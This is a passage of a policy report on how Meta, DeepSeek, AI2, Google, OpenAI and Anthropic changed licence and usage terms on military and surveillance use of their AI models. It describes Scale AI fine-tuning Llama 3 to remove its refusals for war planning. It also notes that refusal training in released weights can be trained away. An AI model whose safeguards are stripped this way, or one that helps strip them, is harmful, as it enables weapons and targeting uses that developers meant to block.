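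Tadross's team removed, or at least reduced, the model's refusals through further training. First they fine-tuned Llama 3 on a large collection of military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy on armed conflict and AI ethics. Then they adjusted its tone with examples of the responses they preferred, many based on the intelligence agencies' own style guides. In its Llama 4 policy, Meta forbids users to "circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". A contractor that wanted to do the same to Llama 4 would presumably need an exception from that rule as well as from the military ban.

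Tadross demonstrated Defense Llama to DefenseScoop alongside an unnamed commercial model. He asked which munition a planner should choose to destroy a hardened structure while limiting damage to a nearby civilian facility. The commercial model declined to answer. Defense Llama gave a long answer listing considerations such as the hardness of the target and its distance from civilian buildings. It also answered a question about Iran's tactics that the other model had refused. The demonstration showed that Defense Llama would answer military questions, but it did little to test whether the answers were right, since Scale chose the questions and only Tadross vouched for an answer.

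Three weeks later, The Intercept (2024) showed experts a similar example from an advertisement on Scale's website. In it, a user asks which guided bombs a fighter jet could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building with minimal collateral damage, and Defense Llama suggests three. Trevor Ball, a former US Army bomb disposal technician, found factual errors in the answer, including a type of 500-pound bomb that the United States does not have. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, thought it failed completely at limiting civilian deaths. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who runs a weapons research firm, called it "generic to the point of uselessness".

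The experts also objected to the question, which left out where the building was, what it was for and who was near it. A trained planner would have asked. They thought a tool that answered without these details was dangerous, especially for a user who knew too little to spot the mistakes.

Scale replied that the picture was a hypothetical example for marketing and did not represent what the finished product produced, and then added the caption "for demo purposes only". That defence has some force, because the experts were judging an advertisement and had no access to the tool, but it is an odd one from a company that was advertising the tool's accuracy. Neither Scale nor the Pentagon has published test results that would show whether this is true. The Intercept got no answer when it asked whether military customers used Defense Llama in the way the advertisement showed, though Bryant was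 sure that no US targeting unit did. Meta declined to comment.

Scale continued to market Llama for defence. Its product page *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense* offers models built on Llama 3 for planning operations and for "Target Analysis". That label could refer to defensive work as well as to choosing what to bomb, since the launch announcement gave the example of planners working out how an enemy might attack an American base.

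Meta has a financial interest in at least one of the companies that benefit from its waiver. It was already an investor in Scale when Clegg made his announcement. In June 2025 it took a 49 per cent stake in the company through a $14 billion deal and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as its own chief AI officer, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). By September, Scale had announced a Defense Department agreement worth up to $100 million.

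There is little detail on other defence uses. Lockheed Martin (2024) built Llama into LMText Navigator, an internal tool that searches and summarises large amounts of company data, and reported that more than 40,000 of its American employees used the tool. Kaplan described a pilot project with the US Army's Combined Arms Support Command that combines AI with virtual and augmented reality to speed up routine repairs. Neither company gave figures on how well the tools worked.

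### Did the ChatBIT report cause the change?

Reuters published its report on a Friday and Clegg announced the exception the following Monday, which suggests a connection. In a story carried by Deccan Herald, two people with knowledge of Meta also said that executives had been worried about harsh regulation of open-weight models and that the Reuters report heightened those fears. They had reason to worry, since Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, responded to the report by calling for export controls to keep American AI out of China's hands. An announcement that Llama was helping the US armed forces would have been a useful answer to critics like him.

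However, Meta had started work well before that weekend. In *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, Meyer (2024) pointed out in Fortune that 14 partnerships would be a lot to assemble in a couple of days. Several of the partners already had work to show. DefenseScoop reported that Scale had developed Defense Llama "over the last year" and that some military users already had it on classified networks when Meta made its announcement. Meta released Llama 3 only in April 2024, so the work on that particular model must have taken less than a year.

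Lockheed Martin's 40,000 users are weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because the company said that they were "already using the capability", which might refer to an earlier version of the tool that ran on a different model.

Meta had also hinted at its plans in public. On 30 October, two days before the Reuters story, Mark Zuckerberg told investors on Meta's *Third Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024) that the company was working with the public sector "to adopt Llama across the US government". The call is weaker evidence of those plans than the state of Scale's product, because Zuckerberg didn't mention defence in those remarks and Meta may already have known that Reuters was working on a story, since the reporters asked it for comment before they published.

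The ChatBIT report may have affected when Meta announced that it was opening Llama to defence work and how Clegg argued for the decision, but it almost certainly did not cause it. Clegg never mentions ChatBIT in his post, but he warns that China is racing to develop its own open models and argues that American ones should become the world standard. Meyer similarly thought the announcement was partly a response to the kind of political reaction that the Reuters story provoked.

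The timing also means that Meta waived the ban before announcing that it had. Scale AI was adapting Llama for war planning while the public policy forbade military use, with no stated exception. Meta must have known, since Scale described Defense Llama as a collaboration with Meta and quoted Meta's chief strategy officer supporting it. Klyman had warned in April 2024 that a company could privately allow what its public policy prohibited, and Meta seems to have done this. American officers were probably already using Llama when Montgomery told Reuters that the Chinese army's use of it was against the policy.

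## What happens when a restrictive licence gives way to a permissive one?

In August 2026, Meta released the model Muse Glimmer under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone, including an army, can use it without asking Meta for the kind of exception it granted for Llama. AI2, DeepSeek and Google had already moved from licences with use restrictions to permissive ones.

Relicensing lifts the restrictions for every user at once, whereas a waiver lifts them only for the users the developer chooses. But a new licence covers only the release it comes with, so the old terms may keep applying for years to older models and anything built from them.

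### Old copies, derived models and successors

The owner relicenses a model by publishing its weights, or those of a successor, with a different licence file. The effect on a user depends on which weights they have.

DeepSeek's change of licence is a convenient example because it took less than a month. On 26 December 2024, the company released V3, a large language model, under its own licence, which banned military use. On 20 January 2025, it released R1, a model that reasons through a problem at length before answering, under the permissive MIT licence. DeepSeek made R1 by further training the base version of V3, so both models have the same design and 671 billion weights.

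People who had downloaded V3 in December still held it under the old licence after R1 came out. DeepSeek put the MIT licence on later models, including an updated V3 in March 2025, but did not reissue the original V3 weights under it. If it had, those users could have relied on the new licence from then on, although it would not necessarily have excused earlier breaches.

Suppose a start-up had fine-tuned the December version of V3 to sort satellite image captions by place. The start-up does not own V3, so it cannot drop DeepSeek's restrictions from its model, and the flow-down clause still requires it to pass the military ban on to its customers. DeepSeek could release its own offshoot of V3 without the ban only because it owned V3. The start-up's simplest way to avoid the restrictions is to repeat its fine-tuning on one of the MIT-licensed models, which would take some computing time but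 no negotiation.

A permissive licence cannot remove restrictions that another developer placed on the original model. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models, which it made by training other developers' models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1's help. Four were based on Alibaba's Qwen and two on Meta's Llama. DeepSeek released the collection under the MIT licence but noted that the Llama-based models came from models under Llama licences. Meta bans military use of Llama, and an army that checked only for the MIT licence could easily miss that ban.

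Small developers often layer terms in this way. Odyssey Labs allows personal and commercial projects with its model only if they comply with both its own licence and the Stability AI Community License. It also adds its own bans on uses such as fraud and identity theft. If Odyssey Labs removed those bans, its users would still have to follow Stability AI's terms.

A company can also add its own terms to a permissively licensed model. The chipmaker NVIDIA offers Glimmer as a hosted model. According to NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer*, the company's trial terms cover the service and its Open Model Agreement covers the model, while the base model remains under Apache 2.0. The extra terms bind only people who choose NVIDIA's version, because anyone can download Glimmer from Hugging Face without them.

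### Why a developer cannot take permission back

A model's owner can loosen its licence with immediate effect and without anyone's agreement, because the change only adds to users' rights. Tightening the licence would take away a right that people already have and may have built a product on.

The wording of the common permissive licences makes them difficult to withdraw. Apache 2.0 describes its copyright grant as perpetual and irrevocable. The MIT licence lacks those words, so a lawyer could argue that an owner may withdraw it. Withdrawal would still be difficult in practice, because everyone who has a copy may give it to others under the same licence, and the owner doesn't know who they are.

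Developers keep little control over a model once they have released it under a licence that allows redistribution. In August 2024, Runway deleted its pages on Hugging Face, including the one for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator it had published. Other users put copies back up, as the licence allowed. Runway was not trying to impose new terms, but deleting the files would not have helped it do so.

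Some RAILs give the developer limited control over copies already released. Under BigScience's OpenRAIL-M, users must make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of a model. A developer could release a new version with a military ban and argue that everyone should move to it. No court has ruled on whether "reasonable efforts" would include accepting stricter terms, and the argument looks weak because the licence's grant of rights is irrevocable. Stability AI's *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022), written for a later version of Stable Diffusion, omits this duty.

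Another partial exception is Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License*, because its list of banned uses is on a separate web page that Meta can edit. Even here, loosening the terms is easier than tightening them. If Meta removed the word "military" from the page, Llama users could presumably rely on the change the same day. If it added a ban, people who had already downloaded the model could object that they had never agreed to it.

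Meta does not seem to have used this route for the military ban. Its developer website now lists Glimmer among its models, but Meta still publishes the Llama 3 policy there.

### Four moves to permissive licences

| Developer | Earlier licence | Later licence | Did the earlier terms ban military use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2 | Dolma: ImpACT medium-risk licence, August 2023 | Dolma: ODC-BY, April 2024 | Yes, for weapons and surveillance |
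| DeepSeek | V3: DeepSeek licence, December 2024 | R1: MIT, January 2025 | Yes |
| Google | Gemma 3: Gemma Terms of Use, March 2025 | Gemma 4: Apache 2.0, April 2026 | No specific clause |
| Meta | Llama 4: Llama 4 Community License, April 2025 | Muse Glimmer: Apache 2.0, August 2026 | Yes |

DeepSeek gave the clearest explanation for switching. In its Chinese-language announcement of R1, the company said it had written its own licence in line with industry practice, but chose a standard one after finding that a non-standard licence could be harder for developers to understand. DeepSeek also changed its terms of service to let people use R1's output to train other models. None of the reasons it gave related to military use.

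AI2's case is unusual because it changed the licence on something it had already released. Dolma is a collection of about three trillion tokens of text for training language models. AI2 first released it under the ImpACT licence for medium-risk material, then moved it to ODC-BY, a database licence whose main condition is that users give credit. A team could now use Dolma to train a weapons system, which AI2 had forbidden a few months earlier.

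In February 2024, AI2 released OLMo, a language model trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0. For about two months, until Dolma's licence changed in April, a weapons company could use the model but not the text it was trained on. AI2 seems more likely to have changed the licence to make the two consistent than because it had changed its view of weapons research.

Google's change did less to open its models to military use, because Gemma's earlier terms had no military clause to remove. They did forbid other uses. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* quotes, for example, a clause against content that helps people harass or bully others. Google had also reserved the right to restrict use that it believed broke its terms, "remotely or otherwise", and had extended the terms to models trained on Gemma's output. Companies had good reason to worry about these provisions, whether or not they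 did military work. When Google released Gemma 4, it presented Apache 2.0 as a response to feedback from developers and said the licence would give them full control over their data and models.

OpenAI is a similar case to these four, though it did not relicense anything. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, under Apache 2.0. It also published a usage policy for them, only a few lines long, that requires users to obey the law and has no military or surveillance clause. An air force could use gpt-oss to propose targets for a lawful strike without violating the licence or the policy.

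A short policy of this kind hardly matters, since users have to obey the law anyway. But other developers might put a military ban in a file next to an Apache licence, hoping to combine a standard licence with a restriction. The ban would be legally weak, because Apache 2.0 lets people pass the model on under Apache's own conditions, and someone who received the weights from a third party might never have seen the extra file, let alone agreed to it.

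### How a wish for simpler terms removes a military ban

MIT and Apache 2.0 are fixed texts, so a developer that adds a ban on weapons to the MIT licence is no longer using the MIT licence. Company lawyers who routinely approve MIT software would have to read the new terms, a task DeepSeek said it wanted to spare people. A developer that wants a standard licence, whether for convenience or a larger following, therefore has to drop all its use restrictions, including those on military use, defamation and medical advice.

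This makes relicensing different from Meta's 2024 exception for Llama, which was a decision about defence work. DeepSeek's move from V3 to R1 should not be read as a decision to arm anyone. Still, DeepSeek had itself added the military ban to BigScience's text, so it must have known that the ban would disappear. At the least, it did not value the ban enough to keep its own licence.

The European Union's AI Act also gives developers a reason to drop military bans, because a model with such a ban cannot count as open source. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, explains that Article 53 excuses genuinely open-source models from some of the Act's documentation duties, as long as they pose no systemic risk.

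That advantage is limited, because a model that regulators consider a systemic risk must meet all the requirements whatever its licence. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption does not cover the most advanced models. The exemption could be a reason to choose Apache 2.0 for a small model like Glimmer, but it gives a developer much less reason to remove restrictions from its best one.

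Some official pressure favours restrictions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* reports that PEReN, a French government centre that advises on digital regulation, prefers very open models but wants their licences to forbid unethical uses. The paper also credits the releases of Llama 2, Gemma, and DeepSeek V2 and V3 with speeding up the adoption of use restrictions. The researchers collected their data in May 2025, and by August 2026 all three developers had put newer models under permissive licences. Their older models and the thousands of variants people have made from them still count as restricted, so a tally of licences on Hugging Face would be slow to show the change.

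### Meta's Muse models

Between Llama and its move to Apache 2.0, Meta spent a few months offering its newest model, Muse Spark, only as a hosted service. Muse Spark launched in April 2026 as the first model in a new family. Fortune (2026) reported that people could use it through Meta's own apps and that selected partners could try it through an API. Meta did not release the weights, so armies could not download them.

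Glimmer followed on 10 August. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a model with 30 billion weights that Meta trained to imitate the larger Muse, a method called distillation. It accepts text, images and video, and people can run it on their own machines to save money or keep data private.

The licence makes a large practical difference to some users. A German arms company would need Meta to lift two restrictions before it could use Llama 4, but it needs no permission to use Glimmer. If ChatBIT's Chinese developers had started from Glimmer, Meta could not have called their work a breach of its licence. Export controls and other laws could still restrict such users.

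Mark Zuckerberg published an essay to accompany the release. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* quotes its phrase "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and suggests that Zuckerberg may simply have wanted to join the other AI executives who write long essays. The phrase fits a policy of giving models to everyone and could be stretched to include armies, but it is too general to count as a reason for ending the military ban.

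On 15 October, Meta released the weights of a much stronger model, with 816 billion parameters, but did not use Apache 2.0 again. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a new "Muse Model License" under which many developers pay nothing, which implies that others must pay or ask permission. Neither this announcement nor PyTorch's companion announcement, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), makes clear whether the licence restricts military or surveillance use.

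Meta's new licence for Muse Spark Open could plausibly either ban or allow military use. Every Llama licence banned it, but Meta had dropped the ban for Glimmer two months earlier and had been seeking defence customers for two years. A contractor should therefore not assume that Meta allows the same uses with Muse Spark Open as with Glimmer.

Meta gave the larger model extra training against misuse. PyTorch explains that the weights have to withstand misuse without the safeguards of a hosted service. This training could make the model refuse some dangerous requests whatever the licence permits. However, users could train many of those refusals away, as Scale AI did with Llama 3, and Meta released Muse Spark Open with software for training it further.

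According to Kitson, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed because of security and performance, but wants to offer good open alternatives. Its strongest model, Muse Wonder, remains proprietary. Wang also wants the centre of open-source AI to stay in the United States. He expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open, and welcomes that. In November 2024, Meta told Reuters that the Chinese army's use of Llama was unauthorised, but it has no practical way to give weights to developers in China while keeping them from the army.

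### Moves towards stricter terms

Stability AI, by contrast, made Stable Diffusion's licensing more restrictive. It released the first public version in August 2022 under a RAIL that had no military clause and allowed commercial use. In June 2024, it released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium under a licence that allowed free use only for non-commercial purposes. Civitai, a website where people share image models, temporarily banned models based on the new version while it sought legal advice. It feared that the licence gave Stability AI too much power over models that other people had built, including any trained on images generated by Stable Diffusion 3.

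Stability AI relented within a month. In July 2024 it introduced the Stability AI Community License, which allowed free commercial use by anyone with annual revenue below $1 million, and applied it to the model it had already released. This relaxed the terms for existing users immediately, but people who preferred the older versions kept using them under the RAIL, and the company had no power to change that.

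This dispute was about money and control and had little to do with war. A clearer example of a new military ban comes from Black Forest Labs, founded by researchers who had worked on Stable Diffusion. On 1 August 2024, it released two open-weight image models. The faster one, FLUX.1 [schnell], had an Apache 2.0 licence. The better one, FLUX.1 [dev], had a non-commercial licence that also banned military and surveillance use. The original Stable Diffusion licence had neither ban.

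The company probably wrote the restrictive licence because it wanted to sell commercial licences for the better model, and included the other bans while it was doing so. Military use seems unlikely to have been its main concern, since it made the other model available to every army on the same day. Meta's first LLaMA licence had a very similar list of bans. Developers seem to add military bans in much the same way as they remove them, as part of a package chosen mostly for other reasons.

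The ban in the FLUX.1 [dev] licence applied to more than the model itself. Black Forest Labs lets people use the pictures the model generates for any purpose, including commercial ones, "except as expressly prohibited", and forbids them to train a competing model on those pictures. The terms also apply to work based on the model. ByteDance's Hyper-SD, a set of add-ons that make image generators faster, includes a copy of the terms in its licence file.

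The commercial terms of a restrictive licence may matter as much to a defence contractor as the military clause. A contractor that wants to use FLUX.1 [dev] commercially must request a separate licence from Black Forest Labs, which can ask what the model is for and refuse. With FLUX.1 [schnell] or Muse Glimmer, the contractor can download the weights and start work, and the developer may never find out.

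## How did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google loosen the rules for their hosted models?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all loosened their limits on defence or intelligence work. They offer their strongest models as the online services ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so a change to a usage policy generally applies to existing customers too. OpenAI deleted its ban on military use in January 2024. Anthropic had never banned military use in general, but in June 2024 it announced exceptions to its other rules for selected government agencies. In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to build weapons or certain surveillance technology, though the pledge was never part of its customers' terms.

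### OpenAI deletes "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version banned users from harming themselves or others, with "develop or use weapons" as an example, but had no general ban on military use. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) compared the two versions two days later.

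OpenAI's old ban was open to the same narrow reading as Meta's, because it listed military use as an example of a physically dangerous activity. OpenAI never resolved this ambiguity. In 2023 it would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, while the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were taking more interest in its models.

The new wording on weapons was slightly broader than the old, because it banned using them as well as developing them. The deletion affected an army's other work, such as writing software, processing supply orders and analysing intelligence.

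OpenAI did not announce that it had dropped the military ban. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) records only that the January 2024 update made the policies clearer and gave more guidance on particular services. According to Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, a newsletter for the technology news site The Information, few people noticed the deletion until The Intercept reported it.

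OpenAI gave two reasons for the update. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, first told The Intercept that the company wanted a few universal principles that ordinary users could remember, now that they could build their own chatbots with its tools. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, and that the update gave it "the ability to have these discussions".

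The second reason explains the deletion better, because "military and warfare" was already easy to remember and a ban on harming others is harder to apply. Felix declined to say whether that ban covered all military use.

Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that the rewrite put more weight on obeying the law and less on safety. She pointed out that weapons development and warfare can both be lawful, and said language models make too many errors to be used for either. Her point about the law fits the policy as a whole better than it fits the weapons clause, which made no exception for lawful weapons.

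Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, objected that a ban confined to weapons would let OpenAI support military operations as long as its models weren't used for weapons development, narrowly defined. She thought it disingenuous to separate a weapon from the command system around it. For example, an artillery headquarters could have ChatGPT summarise reports on enemy positions. This would not involve developing or using a weapon, but the summary might help an officer decide where to fire.

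Some military use had begun before the change. The Intercept found signs among the custom chatbots on OpenAI's site that American service members were using the technology to speed up paperwork. The DARPA project followed the change, and OpenAI later agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified systems, as it described in *Our agreement with the Department of War*.

OpenAI has since restored some restrictions. By October 2025, its *Usage policies* forbade "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". An update that took effect on 20 November 2026 added law enforcement to that rule. The weapons clause now covers developing, procuring or using weapons, explicitly including conventional ones.

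As written, this is stricter than the policy of January 2024. Under that policy, an army office that wanted help with a maintenance schedule could rely on the general rules. It may now have to ask OpenAI first, depending on whether maintenance counts as a "national security purpose". But OpenAI can also grant partners case-by-case exceptions to "certain restrictions", which it does not specify. Each exception covers one partner and one approved use, and may require written terms.

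The weapons clause alone doesn't show what a government can do with OpenAI's models. The usage policy refers to a separate document, the Principles for National Security Partnerships, which accepts that OpenAI's technology may support intelligence work and offensive and defensive military operations. Targeting is "not categorically disallowed", though systems that automate much of it require closer review.

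Under its principles, OpenAI will not support a system that finds, selects and attacks targets by itself without "appropriate" human authorisation. People must decide in advance what type of target the system may attack, where and for how long, but they need not approve every action. In its announcement of the Pentagon agreement, OpenAI said more simply that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The principles appear to allow more. For example, they might permit a drone that searches a set area for tanks for an hour and attacks those it finds, if a commander has set those limits, although most people would call it an autonomous weapon.

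OpenAI describes the principles as an "evolution" in its approach and cites changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and threats. It argues that accountable democratic institutions, not private companies, should decide how governments use AI. It expects its decisions on particular requests to build up into a kind of case law. But it promises to share those precedents only within the company, so outsiders may never learn how it interprets "appropriate".

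### Anthropic writes exceptions into government contracts

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which took effect that September, did not ban military use in general. It forbade anyone to "design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons" and forbade businesses to use Claude for "battlefield management applications". An army could still have used Claude to draft a training manual. In Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), the word "military" appears only in a rule against interfering with military bases.

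Anthropic's 2024 policy took effect on 6 June and added a sentence that was not in the 2023 policy. It allows Anthropic to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt its restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal powers, provided that Anthropic judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate.

This is a waiver, like Meta's for Llama, but Anthropic's published policy provides for it, so readers can see that some agencies may have different terms.

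Anthropic's first exceptions, described in *Expanding access to Claude for government*, let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of possible military activity. Anthropic suggested that such a warning could give diplomats time to prevent a conflict.

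All other restrictions stayed in place, including those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. An agency with an exception could ask Claude whether a neighbouring country's troop movements pointed to an invasion, but it could not ask for help aiming missiles at the troops. The exceptions also applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a grade in Anthropic's system for matching safeguards to how dangerous a model might be.

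Anthropic announced the exceptions itself, so journalists did not have to discover them by comparing versions of the policy. It justified them by saying that government users had particular needs, missions and legal powers, and that careful exceptions would allow beneficial uses. But the announcement did not include the names of any agencies or the contract terms.

Anthropic also made a smaller change without explaining it. The 2023 policy had forbidden people to "utilize" weapons with Claude's help, but the 2024 version listed only producing, modifying, designing, marketing and distributing them. The omission was probably a drafting accident, because Anthropic still described its general policy as restricting the "use of weapons".

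Amazon soon offered two Claude models through its online marketplace for American intelligence agencies. In November 2024, Anthropic joined Amazon and the defence software company Palantir to bring Claude to intelligence and defence agencies on a system cleared for secret data, according to *White House officials reportedly frustrated by Anthropic’s law enforcement AI limits*. Some AI ethicists thought this contradicted Anthropic's emphasis on safety.

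In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for agencies that handle classified information. The Washington Times (2025) reported that agencies at the highest level of US national security were already using Claude Gov, and that Anthropic expected the models to help with intelligence analysis, threat assessment, operational support and strategic planning.

Operational support and strategic planning go beyond the foreign intelligence analysis that Anthropic had allowed a year earlier. Planning might not have needed an exception, since the general policy did not forbid it, but operational support could come closer to battlefield management, which the policy did forbid. It is unclear from the public text whether Anthropic widened its exceptions or kept this work within its ordinary rules. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over the company's limits.

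The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026 and keeps the sentence on government contracts word for word. Its weapons section is much longer than the single entry of 2024 and makes clear that the ban covers firing weapons as well as making them. It forbids developing or operating software for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", and putting weapons on drones or other unmanned vehicles.

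Anthropic's current rules are looser on trade in weapons. In 2024, the company banned the use of its models to market or distribute any weapon. It now bans only illegal purchases, sales and transfers, and attempts to get round export controls and licensing, so a licensed gun shop could apparently use Claude to write its advertisements.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. The changes draw partly on misuse in weapons development and surveillance that the company had seen over the previous year. The new policy also states that its bans do not exclude any industry, so an arms manufacturer may be a customer if it does not use Claude for banned work. Edge Impulse's licence, by contrast, excludes military organisations altogether.

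### Google withdraws a pledge that bound no customer

Google's limits began with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. After an outcry over its involvement, Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles in June 2018, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) by EPIC, an American privacy group.

Google called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products. They included a list of "AI applications we will not pursue", with four entries:

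- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, or to help directly in doing so
- surveillance technologies "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Even then, Google promised in the same post to keep helping armed forces with cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. An army logistics program would probably have been acceptable too, because its principal purpose is not to injure anyone.

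On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the principles with three broad themes (bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration) and dropped the list of forbidden applications. Google's *Responsible AI*, the accompanying blog post, gave several reasons: AI had become a general-purpose technology, governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks, and there was now a global competition for AI leadership. Google wrote that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security".

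Google's blog post did not mention that the company had dropped its pledge on weapons. Journalists found out by comparing versions of the page. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) relied on screenshots of the old page for *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, and when they asked Google for comment, a spokesperson sent them the blog post. Maruf found the earlier text on the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, for *Google erases promise not to use AI technology for weapons or surveillance*. Senator Markey's office complained in its *Letter to Google on AI principles revisions* that the post came no closer to acknowledging the change than a vague line about pursuing AI responsibly.

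Parts of the old list survive as general guidance. Google's *AI Principles* still include a test of whether a project's likely benefits substantially outweigh its foreseeable risks. They also still refer to international law and human rights, and call for "appropriate human oversight". But nothing replaces the entries on weapons and surveillance. In 2018, Google would have had to reject a proposal for a missile guidance system because of its purpose, whereas under the new principles it would have to weigh the system's benefits against its risks and could decide to build it.

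Google's pledge was a published principle, not a licence. It described what the company would "design or deploy", and customers did not agree to it when they signed up. If an arms company had used Google's cloud to help design a missile, the pledge would have given Google no contractual claim against it.

Customers agree instead to the product terms, which hardly changed. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last modified seven weeks before the principles changed, has no clause on military use or weapons. The closest clause bans content that facilitates "violence or the incitement of violence". Read literally, this would cover a plan for an air strike, but Google may make exceptions where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm. In *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google described that version as a simplification that added no new rules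 and did not affect enforcement.

When Google dropped its pledge, it changed what it might build for an air force, but an air force already using Gemini therefore kept the same rights. The difference matters because a general chatbot is of limited use for aiming weapons, and a defence ministry may want a custom system. Google had drawn the same distinction in 2018, when it listed its degree of involvement, from offering general tools to developing custom ones, among the things it would consider.

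The rules for Google's cloud services are no stricter on weapons. The version that Google (2026) published in February did not mention weapons. By October 2026, the policy had a weapons clause, but only for Google's mapping service. That clause forbids customers to assist in using weapons if the use is likely to break the law. The general terms prohibit violence that can cause death, but they list it as an example of illegal activity, so they do not clearly cover a lawful military strike.

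Google has kept its 2025 principles, and its *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026) describes them as still guiding its work. By September 2025, its cloud business had joined Meta's Llama partners, and Google has taken on Pentagon AI work of its own.

### What happened to the limits on surveillance

The rules on surveillance changed differently from the rules on weapons. Anthropic's first exceptions allowed intelligence work but kept the ban on weapons uses. Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance on the same day, but its product terms still forbid customers to use its AI to track or monitor people without their consent. An earlier version of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* contained the same ban. Google's terms therefore restrict surveillance more clearly than weapons.

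Anthropic's general ban on surveillance has grown more detailed with each version. The 2023 text forbade tracking a person's location, behaviour or communications without consent. The current policy also covers a person's property, online activities and associations, and applies to analysing old data as well as live monitoring. Anthropic now also forbids building or improving tools for the kinds of surveillance it bans, so a software company could not avoid the rule by selling the finished product to someone else.

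In 2023, Anthropic banned all law enforcement uses apart from a few by American police forces, such as accounting, summarising documents and analysing data to find missing people. The 2024 version dropped the restriction to American forces. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) reworded the rules to make them clearer but kept the existing limits on surveillance.

The current policy bans particular activities rather than all police work. The banned activities include facial recognition, predictive policing, monitoring people during investigations, and suggesting whom to investigate or arrest. Police may use Claude for legal research. The policy no longer includes the permission to search for missing people, and since a missing person can't consent to being tracked, a detective would have reason to ask Anthropic before using Claude for such a search.

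Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* compared Anthropic's broad limits with an OpenAI rule against the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals". A government could argue that OpenAI's rule does not apply to monitoring authorised by a law or a warrant.

For ordinary users, OpenAI's current policy closes most of that gap. It forbids monitoring or profiling other people's private information "without their authorization", meaning the permission of the person concerned. It also flatly bans live biometric identification in public places and facial recognition databases built without consent.

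The table applies the current policies to four kinds of government surveillance, leaving aside any private exceptions.

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching faces in a live street-camera feed | Forbids | Forbids | Probably forbids |
| Searching last week's footage for a suspect's face | Requires approval | Forbids | Probably forbids |
| Predicting who will commit a crime | Forbids if based only on personal traits or profiling | Forbids | No specific clause |
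| Analysing the messages of people abroad | Requires approval | Forbids in most cases | Probably forbids |

Google's ban on tracking people is so short that it is unclear which uses it prohibits. It has no exception for police with a warrant, so on its face it is stricter than Meta's rule for Llama 4, which does not apply to anyone with a legal right to process the information. But Google may grant exceptions for public benefit, and the policy applies only to products whose terms refer to it.

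Private exceptions matter most in the last row. Anthropic's 2024 contracts allowed some agencies to use its models for foreign intelligence analysis, and according to Gizmodo, agencies were using Claude for national security work while the policy still restricted domestic surveillance. OpenAI also treats people at home and abroad differently. In its national security principles, it refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, which it defines as a government's surveillance of its own population or of other people within its jurisdiction. Reading the messages of a whole foreign city would fall outside that definition, though OpenAI would still have to approve the work and could refuse it on other grounds.

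Even domestically, the principles forbid only "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring, along with abuses such as punishing people for exercising their rights. The word "unauthorized" again causes difficulty when the partner is a government. If a legislature passed a law letting an agency search every citizen's travel records, the agency could call its searches authorised and, if the law set some conditions, constrained too.

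## Can a government buyer make a company give up its restrictions?

A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can usually buy from someone else. In early 2026, the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, instead demanded that Anthropic drop its last two limits on the military use of Claude. When Anthropic refused, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and every defence contractor. Anthropic kept its limits and sued. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully, but neither has held that the department must accept Anthropic's terms.

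### The July 2025 contracts

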